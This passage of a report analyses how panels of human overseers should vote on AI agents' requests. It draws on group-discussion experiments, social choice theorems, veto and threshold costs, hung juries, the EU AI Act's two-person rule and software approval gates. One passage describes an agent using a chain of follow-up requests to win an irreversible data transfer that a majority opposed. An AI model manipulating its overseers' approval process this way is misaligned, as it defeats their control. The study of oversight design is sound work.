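Other groups had a facilitator, a language model that summarised the chat, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative if the group seemed to agree too quickly. It did not have the candidates' ratings. Every member chose the best candidate in 56.5% of these groups, whether the model wrote to the whole group or to each member privately. Members shared 2.3 of the six facts when it wrote to the whole group. They shared 1.9 when it wrote privately, but that increase over groups without a facilitator could easily be due to chance.

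Part of the improvement may come from greater agreement rather than better judgment. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, and groups with a facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously. If only two members chose the best candidate, the group counted as wrong, even though a majority vote would have produced the right decision. The benefit may therefore be smaller for a panel that decides by majority vote.

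A larger experiment had a less encouraging result. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, gave 281 groups of five people ten minutes to choose a city for a sporting event. Each member's information made the same inferior city look best. Some groups had a language model as facilitator, some had a human facilitator, and others saw only a message asking them to share what they knew.

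| Help given | Groups in which every member added a new fact | Groups whose shared facts favoured the best city | Groups that chose the best city |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 60% | 31% |
| One message | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| Human facilitator | 47% | 47% | 30% |
| Language model | 61% | 63% | 23% |

With the language model's help, each group shared about three more facts than it would have otherwise. But the differences in how many groups chose the best city were small enough to be due to chance. Even without a facilitator, the facts that groups mentioned favoured the best city about twice as often as the groups chose it. Like the people who read the full transcript in Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's experiment, they had the evidence and still preferred the option that had first looked best.

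The facilitator tested by Córdova and colleagues was a newer model that decided when to step in, while the one tested by Alsobay and colleagues sent a message every 90 seconds and did not argue against an early consensus. But the members' starting opinions may matter more than this difference. Members in the 2026 experiment began with information that favoured different candidates, which gave them a reason to share what they knew, whereas those in the 2025 experiment all began with the same wrong preference. Three overseers who have read the same reassuring summary are in the same position as the 2025 groups, so the less encouraging result from that experiment is probably the better guide for them.

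It is unclear whether early disagreement helps by itself. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations (2006)* presents dissent as an aid to good decisions. But when Stasser and Titus arranged the information to divide groups between two inferior candidates, 12% of groups chose the best one, compared with 24% when the information favoured a single inferior candidate. The difference was not significant, but it gives no sign that disagreement between two wrong answers helps. All seven groups that chose the best candidate despite divided information included at least two people who already preferred that candidate. Likewise, the useful dissenter on a panel of overseers is someone who has noticed the danger in the agent's action.

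Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues found in *Information sampling and group decision making* that groups following an advocacy procedure discussed more shared facts, and more facts known to only one member, than groups that talked freely. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* suggests that groups may overlook fewer facts known to only one member if they think the task has a demonstrably correct answer. Asking overseers "what could this delete that we need?" may therefore work better than asking whether they are comfortable with the request.

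These results also suggest changing the usual order. Overseers could each write down any warning signs, without giving a verdict, and read the combined list before their first vote. In the deletion example, each overseer would then see all three signs before voting. The experiments above did not test this, and it would not remove the problem completely, because people form preferences while reading. The organisation would also lose the independent first votes it needs to measure whether its overseers make the same mistakes. As a compromise, each overseer could record a private vote along with the warning signs, and everyone would see only the signs before the final vote.

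### The time it takes

Discussion costs much more than reading. Suppose three overseers review 1,000 requests and spend 33 seconds on each, the median for the fullest version in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. Adding other steps would take roughly this long:

| Activity | Working time for 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| Three overseers read every request | 28 hours |
| Each spends half a minute writing down warning signs | 25 hours more |
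| All three discuss each split vote for five minutes | 68 hours more |
| All three discuss every request for five minutes | 250 hours more |

The third row uses the running example, in which three independent overseers disagree about 27% of safe requests and 63% of harmful ones. Discussing only split votes saves nearly three-quarters of the discussion time, but it cannot prevent a false approval when everyone approved at the start. Under majority rule, the panel approves about 2.2 harmful actions per 1,000 requests, including about 0.3 per 1,000 that are approved unanimously. If the overseers in effect share one judgment half the time, as in the earlier model, these figures rise to about 2.6 and 1.6, so most false approvals would never be discussed.

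The request to delete the storage folder would be one of them, since all three overseers would approve it at first. An organisation could catch such cases by asking overseers to list any warning signs they see in each high-risk request, and holding a discussion if anyone lists one or if the first votes are split. Overseers would need to list only facts specific to the request, because a general warning such as "deletion is irreversible" would trigger a discussion of every deletion request.

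## When overseers want different things

Overseers who pool everything they know may still disagree. Suppose an AI agent at a subscription company asks to send two years of customer-support conversations to an outside firm, which will study why customers cancel. A privacy officer, a product manager and a representative of the customers judge the request. All three expect the study to reduce cancellations, put the chance of a leak at 1%, and know that the company cannot take the conversations back once they are sent. The product manager approves the request, but the other two block it.

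Past outcomes could not show who is right. Suppose the company had approved ten similar requests, and afterward cancellations fell, nothing leaked, and 40 customers complained that nobody had asked them. The product manager would count all ten as successes, while the customers' representative would count them all as harmful because the company shared private conversations without permission. Since they disagree about which actions were harmful, they can't agree on values for p_S and p_H. Planted requests have the same problem, because whoever plants them has already decided which ones are harmful.

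There is therefore no accuracy to base weights on here, and estimating weights from agreement could do harm. If two of the three overseers share the same priorities, Dawid and Skene's method would treat the third's different priorities as mistakes and give that person's votes less weight. Past outcomes still help with the factual part of a dispute, such as whether 1% is a good estimate of the chance of a leak.

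### May's theorem

When no answer is correct independently of the vote, an organisation can still ask whether a rule treats people and options fairly. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that with two options, only majority rule meets four conditions. For an agent's request, the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* amounts to this:

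1. *Universal domain:* the rule gives a result (approve, block or tie) for every possible combination of votes.
2. *Anonymity:* if overseers swap votes with one another, the result stays the same.
3. *Neutrality:* if every overseer switches to the opposite vote, the result switches too.
4. *Positive responsiveness:* if some overseers switch from block to approve and nobody else changes, an approval stays an approval and a tie becomes an approval.

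The proof for three overseers is short. By anonymity, only the number of approvals matters. Suppose two approvals and one block did not get an action approved. By neutrality, two blocks and one approval would then not get it blocked, so that vote would end in a tie or an approval. If one of the two blockers switched to approving, positive responsiveness would require an approval. But the vote would now have two approvals and one block, which contradicts the assumption.

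Hansen (2009), in *Kenneth O. May*, gives an example of a rule that breaks each condition while keeping the other three. The rules for overseers sort in the same way:

| Rule | Condition it gives up |
|---|---|
| Majority of an odd-sized panel | None |
| Veto for everyone, or a high threshold such as four of five | Neutrality |
| One approval is enough | Neutrality |
| Majority by weight, with weights unequal enough to change some decisions | Anonymity |
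| Veto for one named overseer only | Neutrality and anonymity |
| No decision either way unless everyone agrees | Positive responsiveness |

An even-sized panel cannot quite meet all four conditions in practice. May's majority rule allows ties, but an agent either acts or does not. If a two-to-two tie stops the action, approval takes three of four votes, which favours blocking.

### Favouring the block

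A high threshold still counts every overseer equally, as Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* points out, so the dispute is about whether it should favour one outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this is sometimes justifiable, giving the presumption of innocence as an example. There is a similar justification when nobody can undo an action. The company can't reverse the transfer after approving it, but it can block it today and still approve it next month, after the overseers have changed their minds or customers have had a say.

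Favouring the block can make overseers less likely to get the outcome they want. Suppose each of three overseers is equally likely to want an action or not, independently of the others. Under majority rule, each gets the outcome they want 75% of the time. If everyone has a veto, this falls to 62.5%, because someone who wants the action needs both colleagues to agree. The Rae–Taylor theorem shows that, under these conditions, majority rule gives each person the best chance of getting their way.

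That result treats an unwanted action and an unwanted block as equally bad. If an action instead harms each person who opposes it L times as much as it benefits each person who supports it, it does more good than harm only when the share of overseers in favour is greater than L ÷ (1 + L). If L is 1, a majority is enough. If L is 3, more than three-quarters must approve, which on a panel of five means four people. On a panel of three, everyone should have a veto once L is above 2, and people who stand to lose something permanently could easily put L higher than 2.

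The difficulty is that setting L means comparing one person's loss with another's gain. The economist Kenneth Arrow thought such comparisons made no sense, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014). A company can still choose a value for L, but that value will be a policy decision rather than a measurement.

A veto also imposes the most cautious overseer's standards on the whole panel. If the privacy officer objects to every transfer of customer data, the company has in effect banned such transfers without deciding to. Blocking an action can also cause irreversible harm, so irreversibility is not always a reason to block. If an agent asks to lock an account that an intruder is using to copy customer records, vetoing the request may let the intruder finish.

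### Giving some overseers more say

One argument for giving overseers unequal votes is that they have unequal stakes in the decision. Suppose deleting old customer messages would be worth 2 to the product manager, 1 to an engineer and −6 to the customers' representative. A majority would approve the deletion, leaving the three worse off by 3 in total. Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) showed that total benefit is highest when each person's vote is weighted in proportion to what they stand to gain or lose. With weights of 2, 1 and 6, the representative would outvote the other two by 6 to 3, and the messages would be kept.

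Most overseers also differ from citizens in an election because they vote on behalf of other people. The representative may speak for 40,000 customers and the product manager for a team of twelve. If each overseer gets one vote, each customer has far less influence than each member of the team.

However, nobody can check how much an overseer stands to lose, and anyone whose weight depends on it has a reason to exaggerate. The company could set weights in advance for each type of action, but then whoever sets the weights may decide the results. In the example, the representative's weight of 6 exceeds the other two combined, so the representative decides every such request and could force through a deletion that both colleagues oppose.

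When an action cannot be undone, giving the customers' representative a veto is safer than giving them a large weight in the vote. The veto protects customers just as well against a deletion they don't want, but gives the representative no power to get a deletion approved. It still treats people unequally, and the company should be able to explain why, for instance because customers bear the loss and have no other vote.

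Equal votes don't guarantee equal influence. If the product manager and the engineer always want the same thing, the third overseer loses every disagreement under majority rule, however strongly that person feels.

### Approve, change or block

Suppose the company adds a third button to the approval screen, "approve with changes". The change would be to remove customers' names before sending the conversations. The overseers rank the options as follows:

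| Overseer | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product manager | Approve | Approve with changes | Block |
| Privacy officer | Approve with changes | Block | Approve |
| Customers' representative | Block | Approve | Approve with changes |

The representative's ranking is unusual but reasonable. Customers should be able to find and withdraw their own conversations, and they can't do that once the names are removed. So if the outside firm gets the data at all, the representative would prefer to keep the names in.

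Suppose two of three overseers prefer approving an action to approving it with changes, two prefer approving it with changes to blocking it, and two prefer blocking it to approving it. The majority's preferences form a cycle, so the panel has no consistent ranking even though each overseer does. Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

If the panel votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the order of voting decides the result, so whoever designs the approval screen can choose the outcome without voting. If the first vote is between plain approval and approval with changes, the panel ends up blocking the action. If it is between plain approval and a block, the panel ends up approving with changes. If it is between approval with changes and a block, the panel ends up giving plain approval.

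An agent that makes follow-up requests could have the same effect. A majority would refuse to send the full conversations, but a majority would agree to send them without names, and a different majority would then agree to add the names. By that point the company cannot get the data back, so the majority's preference for blocking over a full transfer no longer matters. To prevent this, overseers should compare a follow-up request with the situation before the first transfer, not only with the current one.

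With three people and three options, 12 of the 216 combinations of strict rankings produce a circle, or about 6%. The share rises with more people or more options, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy it can be much lower if people's preferences are not random. Circles cannot occur under majority rule if the panel has an odd number of members and their preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that the options form a line, such as from most to least permissive, and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. In the example, nobody would then rank the middle option, approval with changes, last. If the overseers are ordered by where their favourites fall on the line, the median overseer's favourite would beat every other option.

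A circle becomes more likely when a change satisfies one objection but creates another, as removing the names did. Talking may help, since polls taken before and after group discussions suggest that it can bring preferences closer to a single line.

Asking each overseer for only one vote avoids the circle but hides how they rank the other options. Goodin and List defend choosing the option with the most votes when a ballot collects only one vote from each person. But if three overseers on a panel of seven vote to approve, two to approve with changes and two to block, the agent would send the full conversations under that rule, even if the other four overseers all ranked that option last. A request should therefore need a set number of plain approvals to go ahead unchanged.

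### Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Arrow proved in 1951 that changing the counting method cannot remove the problem entirely. He considered rules that turn several people's rankings into one ranking for the group. If there are more than two options, no such rule meets all five of these conditions:

- It accepts every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties but never a circle.
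- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No one person's strict preferences always become the group's.

The theorem does not apply to a choice between only approving and blocking. It also does not cover rules that use grades, or measures of gain and loss that can be compared between people, because it allows only rankings as input. Finally, it shows that no method works for every combination of rankings, but a panel with single-peaked preferences may never produce a combination that causes trouble.

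Vetoes only partly solve this problem. The philosopher Allan Gibbard considered rules that keep Arrow's other conditions but don't require ties to be consistent, so A can tie with B, and B with C, while A beats C. Every such rule gives one or more panel members a veto over ranking one option above another. If everyone on the panel has a veto, most disputed comparisons end as ties. In the example, no option beats any other, so the default applies.

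Another way to settle conflicts is to give people the final say over their own affairs, but the economist Amartya Sen found a problem with this too. Suppose an agent could test a new filing system on the legal department's archive, on the sales department's, or on neither. The sales director's first choice is Legal's archive, then Sales', then neither. The legal director would prefer no test, but would rather have it in Legal's archive, under close supervision, than in Sales'. If each director controls their own archive, the test takes place in Sales', although both would prefer Legal's. Sen proved that no rule can always avoid circular rankings, respect unanimous preferences and give at least two people the final say over one pair of options each. Some theorists reply that the last condition is a poor definition of individual rights.

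The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, applies to rules that accept all possible rankings, always choose a single winner, and can produce at least three different outcomes. Unless one person is a dictator, every such rule sometimes gives someone a reason to submit a false ranking. In the example, suppose the panel first votes between the two kinds of approval and then votes between the winner and a block. If everyone is honest, the panel blocks the transfer, which is the product manager's last choice. If the product manager instead pretends to prefer approval with changes, that option wins both votes.

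This may not be bad. Dowding and van Hees (2008) argue that manipulation is acceptable when voters support a compromise that they truly prefer to what would otherwise win, which is what the product manager did. The theorem also does not show that people will vote strategically. To do that, they need to know how others will vote. Members of a large electorate rarely do, but three colleagues who review requests together every week may.

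When the options can be ordered from low to high, as with how many conversations to send, one remedy for exaggeration is to have each overseer name a number and take the median. If the answers are 0, 1,000 and 10,000, the panel sends 1,000. The overseer who wants 10,000 gains nothing by asking for a million, because the median would still be 1,000, and the overseer who wants none can't ask for fewer.

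### Why a yes-or-no vote can be honest

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply to a choice between approving and blocking, because there are only two outcomes. Under any threshold rule, or a weighted rule with no negative weights, switching a vote from block to approve can help an action pass but never stop it. In a single vote, an overseer who wants the action to go ahead therefore has no reason to vote against it, whatever the others do. Across several requests, overseers may still trade votes, each approving an action they dislike in return for support on another.

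Giving overseers only two buttons removes one reason for strategic voting, but not the one described earlier under pivotal voting, which can lead overseers with a shared aim to vote against their own evidence. The product manager knows which outcome she prefers, and learning how her colleagues voted would not change her mind. But an overseer with a private doubt about a backup does not yet know which outcome she prefers, because that depends on what her colleagues have seen, which their votes help to reveal.

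### Two tests for one action

Companies often want reasons as well as a verdict. Suppose an action may go ahead only if someone with the right authority asked for it and the risk is acceptable. Three overseers answer both questions and then draw the logical conclusion:

| Overseer | Authorised? | Risk acceptable? | Approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy officer | Yes | No | No |
| Customers' representative | No | Yes | No |
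| Product manager | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority finds that the action passes each test, but a majority also blocks it. Legal scholars call this the *doctrinal paradox* because they first noticed it in courts with several judges. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives the example of a contract case in which judges must decide whether a contract was valid and whether the defendant breached it. It also describes a version with three tests, in which each person thinks a different test fails. Everyone then rejects the conclusion, although every test passes by two votes to one. If a company with three tests counted only the votes on the tests, its agent could take an action that every overseer wanted to block.

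List and Pettit proved that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. Their theorem concerns at least two people who judge two separate claims, the combined claim that both are true, and the denial of that combined claim. No method can turn their judgments into a group judgment that is always complete, consistent and logically closed (meaning that the group accepts whatever follows from its other judgments) while meeting three conditions:

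- *Universal domain:* it accepts every combination of rational individual judgments.
- *Anonymity:* it treats all the people alike.
- *Systematicity:* it treats all the claims alike, so the same pattern of votes always gets the same result.

The overseers in the table show why. Two accept "authorised", two accept "risk acceptable" and two accept "it does not pass both tests". Because each claim has two supporters, the method must accept all three or none. Accepting all three is inconsistent. If it rejects all three, completeness requires it to accept "it passes both tests", which implies that the action is authorised, a claim it has rejected.

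A company therefore has to give something up. It can let the votes on the tests determine the conclusion, count only the votes on the conclusion, or let any overseer stop the action by failing it on either test. To compare these methods, suppose that both tests concern facts and that three overseers judge each test with the error rates from the running example. Each overseer passes the action 90% of the time on a test it should pass and 30% of the time on a test it should fail, and all mistakes are independent.

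| Method | Approved when both tests should pass | Approved when one test should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Majority on each test | 94.5% | 21.0% |
| Majority on the conclusion | 90.5% | 17.9% |
| Veto on each test | 53.1% | 2.0% |

Voting on the tests is more lenient than voting on the conclusion, because one overseer's mistake about authority and another's mistake about risk do not add up to two votes to block. If harmful actions fail exactly one test, voting on the conclusion is better once the stakes ratio B is above about 1.3. A veto on each test gives the same decisions as a veto on the conclusion, since all three overseers judge that an action passes both tests exactly when all three would approve it. This avoids the paradox but blocks nearly half of the actions that should go ahead.

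Voting on the tests gives the agent's users a reason they can act on. If the action failed only on authority, they can get permission. But it encourages dishonest answers. The privacy officer in the first table believes the action is authorised but wants to block it because of the risk. The officer can make the action fail the test of authority by answering "no" to both questions. The officer would have no reason to answer dishonestly if the overseers voted only on the conclusion.

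List and Pettit also consider requiring more than a majority on every claim. With three claims to vote on (the two tests and the conclusion), a threshold of more than two-thirds, or four votes on a panel of five, keeps the accepted claims from contradicting each other. The panel may then find that the action passes both tests but not reach four votes either to approve or to block it. List and Pettit warn that a group which can act only on near-agreement may get nothing done. Deadlock matters less for an irreversible action, because the company can treat the lack of a decision as a block.

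The two tests may also need different treatment. Whether a manager authorised the transfer is usually a fact that somebody can look up, so the company should check its records rather than hold a vote. The company can't look up whether a 1% chance of a leak is acceptable, because that depends on what people value.

### Social choice in AI training

AI researchers already use *social choice theory*, the study of how groups combine preferences, but mostly in work on training models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and a second model learns from the comparisons to score new answers. When the people disagree, training the second model combines their preferences, even if the developers never chose a voting rule.

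*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer et al., 2024) argues that developers should use social choice theory to help decide who gives feedback, what kind they give and how to combine it. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes how the theory can show when training methods are certain to violate reasonable conditions. Much of the research since 2024 has examined the rule that standard training follows by accident when it combines feedback.

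According to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), the standard method ranks answers in the same order as the *Borda count*, in which each voter gives an option more points the higher they rank it. The Borda count violates Arrow's condition that the group's ranking of two options should depend only on how each voter ranks those two. In a 15-voter example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, option z beats option x by 52 points to 51. One voter then reorders other options without changing which of x and z they prefer, and x wins by 52 to 51.

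*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) takes it as obvious that a trained scoring model should respect unanimous and majority preferences, and studies the trade-offs of requiring this when the model can represent only some rankings. Developers can instead train a model on a written list of principles, often called a constitution. But *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that people must still agree on whose principles to include and how to settle conflicts between them.

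These results do not apply directly to a panel judging one action. A model gives many answers, so its developers can balance different people's preferences across them. One training method, Nash learning from human feedback, corresponds to a voting rule that can choose among options by lottery. In the circle above, that rule would give each of the three options a one-third chance. A lottery may be a fair way to choose the style of an answer, but few customers would accept one for deciding whether to send their conversations to another company.

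*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) combines people's preferences about an AI system's whole policy, meaning how it behaves in every situation. One of its methods uses the economist Hervé Moulin's proportional veto core, which lets each fraction of the group reject the same fraction of the options. If three overseers were choosing among seven versions of a policy, each could reject their two least favourite versions, and at least one would remain. With only two options, the method amounts to majority rule, because one overseer in three can't reject either option but two together can reject one.

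Their method also requires a mathematical description of what each person values in every situation, which no approval panel has. *A PAC Framework for Aggregating Agents' Judgments* (Zhang and Conitzer, 2019) uses data closer to an approval log. It describes how to learn a general policy from several people's judgments of individual examples. A company could similarly learn a policy for routine requests from its overseers' past votes. It would first have to decide what to do about conflicting values, since a policy learned from majority votes would repeat the majority's preferences in every later case.

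Two proposals from May 2026 deal more closely with approving agents' actions. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) proposes that the people an AI system affects decide whether to authorise each use of it. They set minimum requirements, such as a limit on bias in a system that filters job applications, and can use medians to settle on a number. At the subscription company, overseers could agree in advance on the highest acceptable chance of a leak. For each request, they would then only have to decide the factual question of whether the chance of a leak exceeds that limit.

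*SARC* (2026), a design for governing AI agents, deals with single actions that serve several parties, such as a purchase involving a manager, a finance department and a supplier. Under its two rules, either every relevant party must authorise the action or any one of them can. The designer has to state which rule applies to each type of action, because an agent that by default needs only one party's authority may act without the consent of the others. For example, if a contract between two parties restricts an action, one party's authority is not enough to check whether the action complies. The design has no intermediate thresholds, so a company that wanted two approvals out of three would have to add that rule itself.

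## Delay, deadlock and escalation in agent deployments

So far, this report has considered each request separately. But an agent may need many approvals to finish one task, and each time someone could block or delay it.

Suppose a task has 20 steps, all safe, and each overseer approves 97% of safe steps. If their answers are independent, one overseer has a 54% chance of approving every step (0.97^20). If three overseers each have a veto, all 60 answers must be approvals, and the chance that the task finishes without a block falls to 16% (0.97^60).

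| Rule | Safe steps approved | Safe 20-step tasks with no block | Average blocks per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overseer | 97.0% | 54% | 0.60 |
| 2 of 3 (majority) | 99.7% | 95% | 0.05 |
| 3 of 3 (veto) | 91.3% | 16% | 1.75 |

The three overseers in the running example each approve 90% of safe requests. If any one of them can veto a step, a safe 20-step task would get through without a veto about once in 550 attempts. For nine in ten of these tasks to get through, each overseer would have to approve 99.8% of safe steps, and an overseer who approves steps at that rate is probably not reading them closely.

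The gap between the veto and majority rules narrows when overseers share judgments. If the three overseers in effect share one judgment on half of the steps, 30% of tasks pass under the veto and 72% under the majority rule. Blocks may also cluster on the same tasks, because an overseer who dislikes a whole project will object to many of its steps, and more of the other tasks then pass without a block.

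Sending fewer steps to the panel helps more than changing the panel's decision rule. If only 3 of the 20 steps are risky enough to need approval, a panel with vetoes passes 76% of safe tasks.

### Waiting for the last answer

Suppose each overseer takes an average time T to answer, and the answer times are independent and follow an exponential distribution, in which the expected remaining wait is always T no matter how long someone has already taken. With three people who could answer, the first answer arrives after T ÷ 3 on average. Two people remain, so the second arrives T ÷ 2 later, and the last arrives T after that. For a safe action that all three approve, the expected wait is therefore:

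- 0.33T if one approval is enough
- 0.83T under majority rule
- 1.83T under a veto

A majority of three is more accurate than a single overseer and also slightly faster, since one overseer would take T. If T is half an hour, the 20-step task spends about 8 hours waiting under majority rule and 18 hours if each overseer has a veto. A panel of five that needs four approvals blocks far less safe work than three people with vetoes, and it is also faster, with a wait of 1.28T when everyone approves.

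Real waits probably vary more than this, since people go on holiday. If each overseer has a 10% chance of being away, at least one of three is away 27% of the time, which stalls a veto panel. A majority vote stalls only when two or more are away, which happens 2.8% of the time.

### More prompts for each person

Adding overseers to each request also changes T, because the same people have to read more. Suppose three overseers receive a total of nine requests an hour, and a review takes five minutes on average. If each request goes to one person and the work is split evenly, each overseer reviews three requests an hour, which takes 15 minutes. Sending every request to all three raises this to nine requests and 45 minutes.

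Each person can handle 12 requests an hour. When requests arrive at random and review times vary, a standard queueing formula gives the average time from a request's arrival to one person's answer, in hours, as 1 ÷ (12 − requests per hour). That is under 7 minutes at three requests an hour and 20 minutes at nine. Under a veto, the agent has to wait for the slowest of the three reviewers, which takes roughly half an hour when each receives nine requests an hour. Tripling the number of reviews, from three to nine an hour per person, therefore makes the agent wait about five times as long. At 12 requests an hour, the queue would grow without limit.

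Over an eight-hour day, each overseer would see 72 prompts instead of 24. That could tire them so much that a majority vote of three would miss more harmful actions than one rested person would. To avoid this, an organisation needs to either add qualified overseers or require approval for fewer requests.

### The cost of reaching agreement

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock described the general trade-off in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They asked which voting rule a sensible person would choose for a group before knowing what it would vote on. Such a person would weigh *external costs*, which people suffer from decisions they did not agree to, against *decision-making costs*, the time and effort of getting agreement. As more people have to agree, external costs fall, reaching zero under unanimity, while decision-making costs rise. The best rule has the lowest total cost,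 and it need not be majority rule or unanimity.

Buchanan and Tullock expected agreement to become extremely difficult under unanimity, because the group needs every member's consent. Each person can hold out for a concession, and would gain in proportion to their "stubbornness and apparent unreasonableness". Buchanan and Tullock also counted the lost value of agreements that never happen. For a panel of overseers, this includes the value lost to false blocks.

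Their theory is about people who want different things, but factual mistakes produce a similar curve. The next table uses five overseers from the running example and 1,000 requests to change a database, 10 of which are harmful. As before, a safe change is worth $200 and a harmful one costs $100,000. Waiting costs $10 for each period T, counted as if everyone approved.

| Approvals required | Loss from harmful changes | Loss from false blocks | Cost of waiting | Total |
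|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | $832,000 | Under $10 | $2,000 | $834,000 |
| 2 of 5 | $472,000 | $100 | $4,500 | $476,000 |
| 3 of 5 | $163,000 | $1,700 | $7,800 | $173,000 |
| 4 of 5 | $31,000 | $16,000 | $13,000 | $60,000 |
| 5 of 5 | $2,400 | $81,000 | $23,000 | $106,000 |

Requiring four approvals costs the least, and the cost of waiting has little effect on that result. Three approvals would become cheaper only if each period T cost more than about $236, which is more than the change itself is worth. When a harmful action would be this expensive, false blocks are the main reason not to require unanimity. Delay matters more for cheap, frequent actions.

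Hoffer and Niederjohn (2025), in *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent*, tested whether people choose rules in this way. They put 85 participants in groups of five, and each group had to agree on a point on a grid. Members lost money according to how far the chosen point was from their own favourite, and the group paid a fee for each vote it collected. Before each of nine rounds, the group chose how many votes a decision would need. Members asked for 2.2 votes on average when distance cost them little and votes cost a lot, and for 3.7 when distance cost a lot and votes cost little.

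No group ever chose to require unanimity. Even so, 7 of the 153 rounds ended without a decision, all under rules that required three or four votes. Groups also earned less on average as they required more votes, partly because, by design, every vote cost money and a group that failed to decide earned nothing. A company loses much less by leaving a doubtful deletion undone, so overseers have better reasons than these groups did to accept a strict rule.

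### Hung juries and the Polish parliament

American criminal juries show how often a group that must be unanimous fails to agree. *Are Hung Juries a Problem?* (Hannaford-Agor, Hans and colleagues, 2002) found that an average of 6.2% of juries hung in the 30 state courts with complete records. The rate ranged from 0.1% in Pierce County, Washington, to 14.8% in Los Angeles County. The rate in federal criminal trials averaged 2.5% between 1980 and 1997.

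These rates are low for groups of twelve. If each juror independently had just a 3% chance of disagreeing with the rest, 31% of juries would fail to be unanimous. But jurors deliberate, and a quarter of those surveyed said they changed their minds while doing so. Many others went along with a verdict they would not have chosen alone. Overseers who vote separately cannot persuade one another, so their votes will probably split much more often than juries' do. If they instead talk until everyone approves, some may approve while still having doubts.

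In a closer study of 382 trials in four courts, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues found that 42% of hung juries had only one or two holdouts. Those juries could have reached a verdict under a rule requiring ten votes of twelve. But the most common reason for deadlock was weak evidence, and most hung juries had begun with a close vote. The researchers therefore argue that dropping unanimity would leave the underlying causes of deadlock in place. An organisation whose overseers often disagree should likewise look at what the approval screen shows them before it lowers the number of votes it requires.

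A veto can do much more damage in a body that has a lot of business to get through, as it did in the Sejm, the parliament of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth. Any deputy could object to a measure, and from 1652 deputies used this right, the *liberum veto*, to end whole sessions and cancel everything already agreed in them. Only one session passed any laws under King Augustus III, who reigned for about thirty years until 1763. Foreign powers paid deputies to use the veto. The constitution of 1791 abolished it.

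Two of its faults could recur on a panel of overseers. First, if overseers vote on an agent's plan as a package, an objection to one step blocks the whole plan, so they need a way to reject steps separately. Second, an attacker who takes over one overseer's account can block everything, including an urgent security fix. That is usually better than letting one stolen account approve everything, but the organisation needs a way to replace a compromised overseer quickly.

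### The European two-person rule

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act, as published in the European Commission's *Article 14*, covers AI systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. An organisation may not act on a system's identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

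The two-person rule has a narrow scope. Statewatch's *Annex I* reproduces the legal definition, which excludes systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a passport gate that compares a traveller with one photograph. The rule also does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A wrong match in these areas could be especially serious for the person concerned.

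The rule is also not yet in force. An amending regulation that took effect in July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the date they start to apply to this group.

This is a veto rule with two overseers, so nobody acts on the match if they disagree. The word "separately" rules out one person simply signing after the other, though this may be hard to enforce. According to the Act's explanatory text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, one of the two may be the person operating the system. The requirement should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and automatically logging both verifications could be enough. But as with double-checked medicines, two names in a log do not prove that two people checked independently.

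### Approval rules in software

Software teams have long required approval from colleagues before a change goes live. On GitHub, a code-hosting service, a team can name up to six "required reviewers" for a deployment, but only one of them has to approve it, which is the most lenient threshold rule. If nobody approves within 30 days, the deployment fails.

Multi-signature schemes, common for holding cryptocurrency, enforce a threshold with cryptography. A transfer needs valid signatures from at least m of n keys, so a program that skips the approval step still cannot move the money. This creates a new risk of deadlock, because the owners can't move the money either if they lose too many keys. If each key independently has a 5% chance of being lost, a scheme that needs all three keys locks its owners out 14% of the time, and one that needs two of three does so 0.7% of the time. A signature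 also proves only that someone used the key, and the key's owner may not have read the transfer.

Several 2026 designs for AI agents add a result between approval and refusal, but software does most of the judging. The prototype in *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* has seven evaluators. Six are programs that check things like policy, dependencies and simulated effects, and the seventh passes cases to a person. A low-risk change needs three approvals from at least two types of evaluator, and a high-risk change needs four from at least three types. For protected resources, the dependency checkers and the human channel can each veto a change.

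The prototype took 58 milliseconds on average to decide, so a strict threshold adds almost no delay. In a simulated test, it blocked or escalated all 2,400 unsafe requests. The designers had planted these faults themselves, so the result shows that the rules worked as written, not that they would catch unfamiliar dangers. With a single evaluator, 61 of 200 cases with malformed evaluator output would have gone through. According to the paper, evaluators that share a data source or blind spot give less protection than the same number of independent ones, and the same is true of people.

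*Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control* (Liu, Ma and Tafazolli, 2026) addresses the risk that a network will change while an agent's request awaits approval, which grows the longer approval takes. For example, an agent might ask to switch off a mobile phone mast because traffic is low, and while a program is checking the request, another agent may change the neighbouring masts that would have to take over. The paper's design ties each approval to a particular version of the network and checks the version again just before acting. The program can approve the request, fetch more evidence, refuse, or pass the request to a person.

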